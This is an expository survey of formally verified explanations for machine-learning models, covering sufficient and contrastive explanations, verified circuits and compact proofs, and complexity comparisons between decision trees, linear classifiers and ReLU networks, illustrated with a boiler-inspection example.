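# Proving that an explanation fits a model: what has been proved, and why mostly for simple models

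## What it means to prove that an explanation fits a model

A machine-learning model is a function: it takes an input, such as a patient's test results or a photograph, and returns an output, such as a diagnosis or a label. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, points out that this holds for every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes), including decision trees and neural networks. An explanation of the model is a simpler object, such as a short list of input features, a score for each feature, a small part of the network or a few lines of program, together with a claim about the function. Most explanation tools produce this object by sampling or approximation. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that score features, work this way, and Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, note that such tools lack provable guarantees.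 A smaller body of work tries to prove the claim as a theorem.

Suppose a model f outputs "inspect" for a boiler if its alarm has tripped, or if it is both old and overdue for service. These three yes-or-no features give eight possible inputs. One boiler has a tripped alarm and is both old and overdue, so f outputs "inspect".

### Four forms of claim

Someone might explain that output by saying that the alarm alone determines it. This is correct, because with the alarm tripped, f outputs "inspect" whatever the other two features are. A set of features that fixes the prediction in this way is a sufficient explanation, also called an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. In the definition that Refaeli and colleagues use, a set S is sufficient for an input x if every input z that agrees with x on S, and lies within a chosen distance ε of x, gets the same label as x. Being old and overdue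 is also sufficient for this boiler, but being old alone is not, since an old boiler with a quiet alarm and a recent service gets no inspection. A contrastive explanation is a set of features such that changing only those features can alter the prediction. The alarm and the age form a contrastive explanation here, because switching both removes the recommendation.

Other explanations give each feature a number. A feature's Shapley value, which SHAP estimates, is the average change in the model's expected output when that feature is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the features one at a time. If all eight boilers are equally likely, the alarm scores 5/24 and the other two features score 1/12 each. The scores add up to 3/8, the difference between this boiler's output of 1 and the average output of 5/8. The claim to prove is that a reported score is exact, or that the true score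 lies between two stated bounds. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes such bounds for neural networks and tightens them until they meet.

A claim can also concern a replacement for the model. "Inspect exactly when the alarm has tripped" is a shorter program than f and agrees with f on seven of the eight inputs. For neural networks, the replacement is often a circuit, a sub-network said to produce a given behaviour of the full network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) requires the circuit's output to differ from the full network's by at most a tolerance δ for every input in a continuous region. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares a circuit with a human-readable reference program and requires both to make the same decision on every input in a declared list.

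The remaining form uses a mechanistic interpretation, an account of the algorithm that the weights carry out, to show that the model's accuracy on some task is at least b. Suppose the right policy were to inspect only boilers with a tripped alarm. Anyone who knows the rule inside f could work out that it errs on one input in eight, without running it on all eight. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) builds such proofs from two parts: a computation that takes the weights and returns a number, and a general argument that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the true accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) gives the explanation to the checking program as a separate input and requires the bound to hold even if the explanation is false,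 so a bad explanation leads to a weak bound rather than a wrong one. Without this requirement, an explanation could include a false claim of high accuracy and the program would repeat it.

### Domain, quantifier and tolerance

Each of these claims has a definite meaning only once its domain, quantifier and tolerance are settled. The domain is the set of inputs the claim covers. The quantifier is how the claim applies to those inputs, such as "for every input" or "on average". The tolerance is the amount of disagreement that still counts as a fit.

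| Claim | Domain | Quantifier | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| These features fix the prediction | Inputs that share the fixed features, often only those near x | Every input | None: the label must stay the same |
| This score is exact or within bounds | All subsets of the other features, plus background data to fill the gaps | A weighted average | Distance between the bounds |
| This circuit or program agrees with f | A region around chosen inputs, or a finite list | Every input | δ, or none if only the decision counts |
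| Accuracy is at least b | All inputs of the task, with their probabilities | An average | Gap between b and the true accuracy |

A proof that an explanation fits a model guarantees nothing about inputs outside the domain it covers. The alarm-only program, for example, doesn't match f on all eight boilers, but it does match f on every boiler that was serviced on time. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) gives a procedure that checks a feature-based explanation against the complete input space with a single call to a logic solver. Most explanations from methods that look only at inputs near a given one failed that check, though they may still have described those nearby inputs well. Somani's largest result covers 1,280 listed prompts, and he has recorded a counterexample from outside the list.

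Different claims in the same work can use different quantifiers. Somani proves that the circuit and program agree on *every* prompt in the domain. His claim that each connection in the circuit matters is far weaker than it may sound, because it requires only *one* prompt per connection where deleting that connection changes the decision.

If the tolerance δ is large enough, any explanation agrees with any model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study interpretable stand-ins that researchers read in place of single layers of language models. For an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, they verify that the stand-in and the model differ by less than 1 in every coordinate when words are replaced with synonyms. A difference of 1 may not be small, though, because the same substitutions changed the model's own internal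 values by about as much.

Somani's proofs are about the circuit in exact arithmetic, but a computer runs it with rounded numbers, so he checks the running version separately.

### Proof and sampling

Random testing can easily miss rare disagreements between an explanation and a model. If the two disagree on one input in a million, the probability that a thousand random tests all miss the disagreement is 0.999999 to the power 1,000, or about 99.9%. A tester would need roughly three million tests to have a 95% chance of finding it even once. After a thousand tests with no disagreement, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand, which is three thousand times the real rate.

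A failure that happens once in a million requests will happen about a thousand times in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe the same problem for safety testing, where a model can behave well in a small trial and still give out dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. They make a statistical forecast from the worst cases seen so far, which is useful but is not a proof. The confidence figures also assume that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. An adversary who picks inputs on purpose breaks that assumption, but a proof over a domain still holds because it covers every input in the domain, however it was chosen.

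When Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image classifiers by checking agreement on sampled inputs, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed within tolerance throughout a small continuous region around those inputs. Searching for bad inputs works better than sampling blindly, but it still takes a proof to put an upper limit on the worst disagreement. As Ladner and Althoff note, an attack that finds a disagreement of a certain size shows only that the worst case is at least that bad.

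Testing amounts to proof when it covers every possible input. Checking eight boilers takes eight runs. Gross and colleagues could still test every input for a model that reads four numbers between 0 and 63, which makes about 16.8 million inputs. They chose four numbers because that was the longest sequence for which this was feasible. The number of possible 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images with 256 brightness levels is 1,889 digits long, so running a model on all of them is not feasible. Researchers are therefore interested in compact proofs, which take much less computation than running the model on every input.

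### What a proof leaves open

A proof that an explanation is correct does not ensure that people will understand it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves with a highlighted stretch and asked them to predict how a simulated AI would classify each curve. Of the 51 people whose highlights always marked the right place, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions correctly, and 14 could state the rule. The 51 averaged 69%, where guessing gives 50%. The highlights showed them where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley, and many never worked that out.

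Formal notation does not help by itself. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people sets of rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens when, and asked whether a robot team that obeyed the rules would always win at capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. People who knew formal methods scored better but were especially prone to overconfidence.

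A proof also does not show that the claim was worth proving. The full list of input features is always a sufficient explanation, and every model has an accuracy of at least 0%, the standard example of a vacuous bound. Ladner and Althoff give a less obvious example, a stand-in that shows the same harmless features for every input. Its features provably get a perfect score for stability when a sentence changes, although they reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff address this by also proving that a stand-in is close to the model.

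Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two research groups explained the same network by incompatible mechanisms, both apparently valid. They argue that choosing between explanations requires criteria beyond accuracy, such as simplicity, and consider compact proofs promising because they take several of these criteria into account. That seems right for claims about accuracy, where a better explanation can lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. Sufficiency provides no comparable test of an explanation's depth, because an explanation is either sufficient or not.

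### Networks and verifiers

Many of the provable cases involve ReLU networks, which pass their input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and, except at the output, replaces negative results with zero. This last operation is the ReLU, max(0, x). As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. The difficulty is that each added unit can double the number of possible patterns of zero and positive units.

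Transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain attention heads. A head gathers information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sequence. One set of weights determines how much attention each token receives, and another determines what information the head passes on from those tokens. Gross and colleagues analyse the two sets separately, as the QK and OV circuits respectively. Proofs are harder for heads than for ReLU layers because heads multiply quantities that both depend on the input.

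To test a circuit alone, researchers use patching, which fixes the activations outside the circuit at zero, at their average, or at values recorded from other inputs. Critics of zero-patching object that such values may never have occurred in training. A circuit that passes under one patching rule can fail under another, so any claim about a circuit should specify the rule.

A verifier is the program that does the proving. A verification query gives it a network, a set of inputs and a forbidden kind of output. The verifier then proves that no input in the set produces that kind of output, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. To check a sufficient explanation, one fixes the chosen features at their values, lets the others vary freely, and forbids any change of label. To check a circuit, Hadad and colleagues join the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared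 input, and forbid their outputs from differing by more than δ.

Verifiers mostly work by computing bounds layer by layer. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units that both compute max(0, x), and its output is the first unit minus the second. The true output is always 0. Simple interval arithmetic uses only the fact that each unit lies between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1 and cannot rule out a value above 0.6. If the verifier splits the input range at one half, each unit varies by at most one half on either piece, so the output must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which rules out any value above 0.6. Better methods use linear formulas instead of intervals and need fewer splits. But the bounds get looser with depth, the number of splits grows, and verifiers run out of time or memory on large models.

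### Smallest explanations and hard questions

People want short explanations, and "short" has two meanings. An explanation is subset-minimal if removing any part of it loses the guarantee. It is smallest, or cardinality-minimal, if no other explanation with the guarantee has fewer elements. For the boiler, "old and overdue" is subset-minimal, since neither "old" nor "overdue" is enough alone, but "alarm" is smallest. Programs usually find only a subset-minimal explanation, by trying features one at a time and dropping each one if a verifier confirms that the prediction still holds without it.

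Trying single removals works for features because fixing more of them never destroys sufficiency. Adding components to a circuit, however, can break it. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network that combines its components by exclusive-or, so two identical components cancel out. One component computes the correct answer, and two others are copies of each other. Removing any one of the three breaks the circuit, but it still works if both copies are removed together. A search that tries only single removals therefore stops at three components, although one is enough.

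Complexity theory studies how hard such questions are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) contains examples from its main classes, all of them questions about explanations.

Consider the problem of deciding whether changing at most k features can flip a model's decision. Finding such a change may be laborious, but running the model once is enough to check a proposed change. The class NP consists of problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way.

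Deciding whether a set of features is sufficient is a coNP problem, because a "no" can be checked quickly using a single input that shares those features but gets another label. For a verification query, finding a counterexample is an NP task, and certifying that none exists is a coNP task.

To decide whether a sufficient explanation with at most k features exists, one must determine whether some set of that size fixes the model's output for all values of the other features. This problem is in the class Σ₂ᴾ. Even a proposed set is hard to check, because confirming that it is sufficient is itself a coNP question. Refaeli and colleagues note that, for general neural networks, this added complexity comes from asking for the smallest explanation instead of a subset-minimal one.

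Once some features are fixed, we can count how many ways of filling in the rest the model accepts. For a boiler with a quiet alarm, it accepts one in four. With fifty free features, there are about a quadrillion cases. This kind of counting problem belongs to the class #P. Computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that class.

Researchers expect no polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in any of these classes, and they believe that Σ₂ᴾ is harder than NP and #P harder still. These results concern the worst case, so a problem may be easier for a particular network. Difficulty also depends on the kind of model. Checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, but Barceló and colleagues show that it takes polynomial time for a decision tree.

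## Decision trees and other small classifiers

The rule for inspecting boilers can also be written as a decision tree, a series of tests in which each result leads to another test or to a decision. Here x1 = 1 means that the boiler is old, x2 = 1 that its alarm has tripped, and x3 = 1 that it is overdue for service. The tree tests x1 first. If x1 = 0, it tests x2 and outputs that value. If x1 = 1, it tests x3. If x3 = 1, it outputs 1 ("inspect"); otherwise it tests x2 and outputs that value. The tree computes "x2 or (x1 and x3)". Two of its five paths end in 0, and both require x2 = 0.

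The path a tree follows to an output can contain more tests than are needed to guarantee that output, though people often treat the path as the explanation. For the input (1,1,0), an old boiler with a tripped alarm and a recent service, the path contains the tests x1 = 1, x3 = 0 and x2 = 1. But x2 = 1 alone suffices, since both paths to 0 require x2 = 0. Using the full path as the explanation would wrongly include the recent service among the reasons to inspect.

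Rearranging the tests would not remove the surplus ones. If the tree tested x2 first, the path for (1,0,1) would begin with x2 = 0, although x1 = 1 and x3 = 1 settle the output without it. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions even a smallest possible tree has surplus tests, and that the surplus can be arbitrarily large. Only a very restricted class of functions has trees without surplus tests. Izza et al. also found surplus tests in textbook trees and in trees from learning programs designed for interpretability. In one of those trees, which classifies tic-tac-toe positions, a path tests five squares although crosses in the two right-hand corners are enough to settle the output.

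### From probabilities to logic

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) explain classifiers that compute the probability of a class and answer "yes" if it reaches a threshold. Such a classifier maps features to yes or no, so a logical formula can express the same function. They compile the classifier into an ordered decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that it tests features in a fixed order and its branches can rejoin. From the diagram they compute minimal sets of features whose values determine the answer.

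One study compiled a classifier that predicts the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes into a diagram with 630 nodes. For one Republican, the shortest explanations each contained nine votes, and reversing any of the other seven would not have changed the prediction. Compilation takes the most computation. It is NP-hard, and the diagram can grow exponentially with the number of features.

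*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) presents a method that doesn't require compiling the model. The method writes the model as a set of constraints and uses a solver to check, one feature at a time, whether the prediction could change if that feature were free to vary. This works for any model that can be written in the solver's language. The tests included neural networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, on datasets with 9 to 32 features. With the faster of the two solvers, an explanation took less than a second on average.

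Both groups require sufficiency over the whole set F of combinations of feature values, with no distance limit ε. In symbols, for a classifier f and an input v, a set S of features is sufficient if

for every z in F: if zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(z) = f(v).

and a set Y is contrastive if

there is a z in F such that zᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(z) ≠ f(v).

In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) prove that sufficient and contrastive explanations determine each other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. The subset-minimal sufficient explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The proof draws on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. If a set of features S shares no feature with some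 contrastive explanation Y, then fixing S leaves all of Y free, and the prediction can change. If S shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, then fixing S leaves none of them entirely free, so the prediction cannot change.

The boiler (1,1,1) has two contrastive explanations, one for each path to 0. Reaching the path x1 = 0, x2 = 0 requires changing x1 and x2, which gives {x1, x2}. Reaching the path x1 = 1, x3 = 0, x2 = 0 requires changing x2 and x3, which gives {x2, x3}. The minimal hitting sets of these two explanations are {x2} and {x1, x3}, the two sufficient explanations given earlier for this boiler.

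In any decision tree, each subset-minimal contrastive explanation comes from a path to a different class, so there are no more of them than paths, and a program can list them all quickly. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who may want to know whether gender occurs in any explanation of the decision. For a decision tree, a program can answer this in polynomial time.

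### Removing one feature at a time

The deletion algorithm, the usual way to search for a subset-minimal explanation, tries to drop one feature at a time. For the input (1,1,0), it runs as follows.

| Fixed before | Feature freed | Can the output become 0? | Fixed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | x1 | No, both paths to 0 require x2 = 0 | x2, x3 |
| x2, x3 | x2 | Yes, through x1 = 0, x2 = 0 | x2, x3 |
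| x2, x3 | x3 | No, both paths to 0 require x2 = 0 | x2 |

One pass is enough, because freeing more features later cannot make x2 removable. A model with n features therefore needs n checks. The result is subset-minimal but can depend on the order in which features are checked. For the input (1,1,1), the order x1, x2, x3 gives {x2}, while starting with x2 gives {x1, x3}.

The total time therefore depends on how long one check takes. For a decision tree, the program goes through the paths that end in another class and looks for one consistent with the fixed features. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

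In a linear classifier, each feature adds a separate amount to a score, and the prediction depends on whether the score reaches a threshold. To check whether a set of features is sufficient for a prediction, a program gives every other feature its least favourable value and sees whether the prediction changes. Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, become linear after taking logarithms. Shih and colleagues give an example of one that decides university admissions from work experience, grades, an entrance exam and whether the applicant is applying for the first time. Their probabilities imply that an applicant with all four in their favour scores 5.82 above the threshold. Losing the good grades would lower the score by 5.57, work experience by 5.38, first-time status by 2.23 and the good exam result by 1.33. Grades and work experience are sufficient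 together, because the other two can lower the score by at most 3.56, which leaves it above the threshold.

One can quickly find a smallest explanation of a linear classifier's decision by first fixing the features whose changes could shift the score most against the decision, and stopping once the rest can no longer overturn it. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) gives an algorithm that does this in log-linear time, or roughly n log n steps for n features. For naive Bayes classifiers, it replaces a method that compiles the classifier, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

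Explanations of monotone classifiers, in which raising a feature never lowers the output, are easy to check for a similar reason. To check an explanation of a "yes", one sets all the features it leaves free to their lowest values and runs the classifier once. The boiler rule is monotone, so x2 = 1 is sufficient for "inspect" because f(0,1,0) = 1.

These shortcuts fail for tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. A random forest, for example, can classify an input by majority vote among its trees. Each tree's paths are easy to inspect, but the vote depends on one path from every tree, and the number of combinations multiplies with each added tree. Researchers therefore use SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true or prove that there are none. The formula describes the trees and the vote, fixes the values of the chosen features, and requires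 the vote to produce a different class. If no values satisfy the formula, the chosen features are sufficient for the original prediction.

Boosted trees add up numerical scores, which makes them less convenient to express as a plain logical formula. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) describes how researchers first used solvers that handle arithmetic and later MaxSAT solvers, which satisfy as much of a weighted set of constraints as possible. Finding an explanation for an ensemble remains hard in the worst case, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that in practice solvers explain large random forests faster than Anchors, a popular sampling-based tool that offers no guarantees.

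### The argument for guarantees

Marques-Silva has argued for years that explanations without guarantees should not be used in high-stakes decisions. He and Ignatiev give the example of two friends who apply for a loan at the same bank. The bank rejects Clive and gives as reasons his age range, 30 to 45, and his income range, 50,000 to 70,000. It approves Bessie and gives her the same reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which tools that treat the model as a black box produced such clashes up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. Sufficient explanations cannot clash in this way, because if those two facts guaranteed a rejection, the bank would have rejected Bessie too.

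The story is a strong argument against tools that present a set of features as the reason for a decision. It is a weaker argument against LIME and SHAP, whose scores do not state a condition that guarantees the prediction, though Marques-Silva separately objects to SHAP's use of Shapley values. He repeats the general argument in *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026), where he calls rigour "paramount in high-stakes uses of AI".

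In the same paper, Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement since the first experiments in computing sufficient explanations for neural networks over the whole input space. Researchers have moved to explanations that hold only within some distance of the input. Anyone who insists on the full guarantee must therefore do without most neural networks. The software also needs checking, because a program can return a set that does not meet the definition, and he cites work that found bugs in publicly available logic-based explainers.

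### Long and competing explanations

Sufficient explanations can be too long to be useful. In the 2018 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues on small networks, the explanations contained 60.5% of the features on average, and for some inputs no feature could be left out. Searching for the smallest explanations helped little, since these still averaged 52.6% of the features on the datasets where the search finished in time. For handwritten digits, a subset-minimal explanation contained about 500 of the 784 pixels on average.

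The length of an explanation depends on the classifier as well as on the method. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and found explanations of three to five votes for the Republican whose shortest explanation with another classifier took nine. Because the classifiers differ, the comparison shows only that fewer votes are enough to determine the prediction in these networks, although the researchers count it in favour of their approach.

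One reply is to relax the guarantee. A probabilistic explanation is a set of features that fixes the prediction with at least a chosen probability when the other features take random values. This can shorten explanations considerably, but the deletion algorithm may no longer return a minimal set, because fixing more features can lower the probability. In the earlier example of the boiler (1,1,0), with free features equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixing nothing gives the output 1 with probability 5/8. Fixing x1 = 1 raises this to 3/4, but also fixing x3 = 0 lowers it to 1/2. With a threshold of 0.6, the deletion algorithm, run in the same order as before, returns {x2}, although the empty set also meets the threshold.

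Finding the smallest probabilistic explanations exactly is also harder than finding ordinary ones, because it combines a search with a counting problem. For trees, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report a relaxed version that takes polynomial time but has weak guarantees of quality. In high-stakes uses, the probabilistic reply loses part of the original argument's appeal, because a rule that holds for 95% of random inputs can still give Clive and Bessie the same reasons for opposite decisions.

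A single classification can have several subset-minimal explanations. The applicant with everything in their favour has three: grades and work experience; grades, exam and first-time status; or work experience, exam and first-time status. No feature occurs in all three. The Republican's classification has 30 explanations. In the digit experiments, a program that tried to remove pixels starting from the top left corner kept mostly the bottom of the image. Ignatiev and colleagues concede that such a result is logically correct but may not satisfy users, and suggest other orders, such as removing pixels far from the centre first.

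The order determines which true explanation people see. A bank could pick an order whose explanation leaves out gender even if another explanation includes it. The remedy is to list all the explanations, or at least to check whether a given feature occurs in any of them. For linear classifiers, a program can list them with polynomial time between one and the next, but there may be too many to read. For example, if a classifier takes a majority vote over 21 yes-or-no features and all are "yes", any 11 of them are sufficient, which makes 352,716 explanations. For trees, the contrastive explanations are a better summary because there are never more of them than there are paths.

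### Inputs that cannot occur

A sufficient explanation must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that never occur. Suppose that every old boiler in a fleet is also overdue for service. For the boiler (1,0,1), x1 = 1 is then enough in practice, because every old boiler gets an inspection. The definition still requires both x1 and x3, because the explanation must also hold for an old boiler with a recent service. The guarantee remains true for the real boilers, and the only harm is a longer explanation. The harm is greater for contrastive explanations, because {x3} counts as a way to change the output even though changing x3 alone would give an old boiler that isn't overdue, and the fleet has none.

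Input constraints can restrict the domain to possible inputs. Marques-Silva describes work that infers such constraints and then computes explanations that respect them. This works well when a simple rule separates possible from impossible inputs, but for images, recognising which inputs are realistic may require a neural network.

In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) study how hard it is to explain a classifier when only realistic inputs count. They add a detector π that outputs 1 for realistic inputs, and call a set of features S sufficient if every z that agrees with the original input on S and has π(z) = 1 gets the same prediction. They prove that, under mild conditions, explaining a classifier on inputs the detector accepts is at least as hard as answering the same kind of question about the detector.

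The proof uses a classifier that outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. Any change to that input changes the output, so explaining the output is trivial until a detector is added. A change then counts only if the detector accepts the changed input, so the explanation depends entirely on the detector. A program that could explain this classifier could therefore answer hard questions about the detector. Trees, linear classifiers and neural networks can all represent this classifier, so the result applies to all of them.

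Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that sorts small images into zeros and ones. Finding a subset-minimal sufficient explanation for the tree takes polynomial time. The task becomes NP-hard if the explanation only has to hold for realistic images and a neural network decides which images are realistic. The deletion algorithm still works, but each check now requires a verification query about that network, so the tree is no longer easier to explain than a neural network.

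The difficulty of finding an explanation depends largely on how simple the detector can be. If the classifier and the detector are both decision trees, a program can still quickly check every pair of paths, one from each tree. For a linear classifier, by contrast, finding the fewest features whose change flips its output takes polynomial time without a detector, but becomes NP-complete if a second linear classifier acts as the detector. This is because two linear conditions can bound a sum of chosen numbers from above and below, forcing it to equal an exact target, and finding such numbers is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

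Like other hardness results, these concern the worst case. Detectors make mistakes, and Amir and colleagues treat theirs as an approximation of the realistic inputs. The proof does not cover a realistic image that the detector wrongly rejects.

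## Comparing model classes by how hard they are to explain

People often say that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not. Barceló and colleagues turn this into a mathematical claim by choosing a question about a model's predictions and working out how hard it is to answer for each kind of model. They call one kind more "c-interpretable" than another for that question if the question is in an easier complexity class for the first kind.

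The comparison covers three kinds of model, all with binary features and a binary output. A free binary decision diagram is a decision diagram in which no path tests a feature twice, but different paths can test features in different orders. Decision trees are a special case. A perceptron is a linear classifier that scores an input by adding up the weights of the features that equal 1. A multilayer perceptron is a ReLU network whose final value is converted to 0 or 1.

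| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Is this set of features sufficient? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| With these features fixed, how many inputs get output 1? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

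A problem is complete for a complexity class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. ReLU networks are never easier to explain than perceptrons or diagrams, which agrees with the common view. But perceptrons are easier than diagrams for finding the smallest sufficient explanation and harder for counting, so no model class is the easiest for every question.

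### Where the order reverses

Counting is easy for a decision diagram because a program can work upwards from the ends of the paths. In the boiler tree, half the inputs that reach a test of x2 get output 1. At the test of x3, one branch always gives 1 and the other gives 1 half the time, so the share getting output 1 is 3/4. Averaging 1/2 and 3/4 at the root gives 5/8, the share of all boilers that get an inspection.

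The same method gives the smallest number of changes needed to flip an output. For the boiler (1,1,1), reaching a 0 takes one change from a test of x2 and two from the test of x3, since x3 must change as well. From the root it takes two changes by either branch, so no single change removes the recommendation.

Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is NP-complete even for a decision tree. The proof uses another NP-complete problem, which can be pictured as deciding whether k fire stations can serve all the towns in a region. One-way roads link some of the towns, and no route leads back to its start. A station serves its own town and every town that a single road from there leads to.

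Barceló and colleagues build a tree with one feature for each town, and explain its output for the input in which every feature is 1. They list the towns so that every road leads from an earlier town to a later one, and the tree tests them from last to first. At the first town with value 0, the tree tests the towns with a road into that one, and outputs 1 if any of them has value 1 and 0 otherwise. If every town has value 1, it outputs 1.

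Suppose some towns are fixed at 1. If stations in those towns would serve the whole map, the first 0 the tree finds must belong to a town with a road from a fixed town, so the output stays 1. If the stations would leave a town unserved, we can set that town and all earlier unfixed towns to 0, and the later ones to 1. The tree then reaches the unserved town, finds no 1 among the towns with roads into it, and outputs 0. A smallest sufficient explanation is therefore a smallest set of stations.

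A perceptron avoids this difficulty because a program can fix the most influential features first (see the previous section). Counting the inputs that get output 1 is harder. For example, if the weights are 3, 5 and 9 and the threshold is 10, three of the eight inputs get output 1. With many features, this means counting how many subsets of a list of numbers have totals below a limit, which is #P-complete.

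This second reversal is less serious than it looks in the table, because the problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. If the weights are moderate whole numbers, a program can record how many combinations of feature values produce each total. With 100 features and positive weights of at most 1,000, that takes roughly ten million additions. Barceló and colleagues also show that a program can quickly approximate the count for any perceptron to a chosen relative accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no program can do this quickly for all ReLU networks.

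### Encoding a formula in a ReLU network

The entries for ReLU networks all follow from the fact that such a network can compute any logical formula. On inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU units can carry out the basic operations:

- NOT x is max(0, 1 − x).
- x AND y is max(0, x + y − 1).
- x OR y is NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which uses the two operations above.

A program can translate a formula into a neural network in polynomial time, handling one operation after another. If a later layer needs an earlier value, a unit that computes max(0, x) copies it. For the boiler rule "x2 or (x1 and x3)", one unit computes a = max(0, x1 + x3 − 1), the next computes b = max(0, 1 − a − x2), and the output is 1 − b.

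Any formula F can be turned into a network that computes it. To find out whether F is true for all values of its variables, we first run the network on the all-zeros input. If the output is 0, F is not always true. If the output is 1, we check whether the empty set of features is a sufficient explanation for that output. The empty set fixes no features, so it is sufficient only if the output never changes, which means that F is always true.

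A fast program for checking sufficient explanations could therefore also quickly recognise formulas that are always true. Recognising such formulas is coNP-complete, so checking sufficient explanations for ReLU networks is at least as hard. It is also in coNP, so it is no harder.

The proof for the fewest changes uses a problem about placing guards in a town so that every street has a guard on at least one of its two end corners. Finding the fewest guards needed is NP-hard. The formula has a variable for each corner and requires at least one of each street's two corners to have value 1. Starting from all zeros, the fewest changes that make the formula true equal the fewest guards. For the counting question, the inputs with output 1 are exactly the solutions of the formula.

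These constructions need only a few layers, so the table cannot distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues distinguish them with a finer classification. Under an additional complexity assumption and a limit on the number of digits in the weights, they prove that finding the fewest changes is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

### Explaining one prediction or all of them

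So far each explanation has concerned a single input. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, call such explanations local and compare them with global ones. A set of features is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input, so that the remaining features never affect the output. The paper also covers redundant features, which occur in no subset-minimal sufficient explanation for an input, and necessary features, which occur in all of them. A feature is globally redundant or globally necessary if it is redundant or necessary for every input.

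| Question (local / global) | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Polynomial / polynomial | Polynomial / coNP-complete | coNP-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP-complete / polynomial | Polynomial / coNP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete / coNP-complete |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete / polynomial | coNP-complete / coNP-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete / coNP-complete |
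| Is this feature necessary? | Polynomial / polynomial | Polynomial / polynomial | Polynomial / coNP-complete |

Π₂ᴾ contains the same questions as Σ₂ᴾ with "yes" and "no" exchanged, just as coNP does for NP. Finding the smallest sufficient set for all inputs, rather than for one, is easier for diagrams and networks but harder for perceptrons.

Finding a smallest explanation becomes easier for diagrams and networks when the explanation must be global, because there is only one subset-minimal global explanation. Suppose S and T are both globally sufficient, and two inputs u and v agree on every feature that S and T share. A third input that takes its values on S from u and all its other values from v agrees with u on S and with v on T, so it gets the same output as both. Therefore u and v get the same output, which means the shared features are sufficient by themselves. The deletion algorithm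 then finds the same set in any order, and that set is also the smallest.

For perceptrons, the hard part is finding out whether a feature ever affects the output. Suppose the weights are positive whole numbers and one feature has weight 1. That feature changes the output only if some of the other weights add up to exactly one less than the threshold. Checking whether they can is the subset-sum problem again. A local check avoids this problem because the fixed features already have values.

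Global explanations are easier to find partly because they contain less information. Each of the three boiler features affects some output, so the only globally sufficient set contains all three. For a particular boiler, "the alarm has tripped" is a much more useful explanation.

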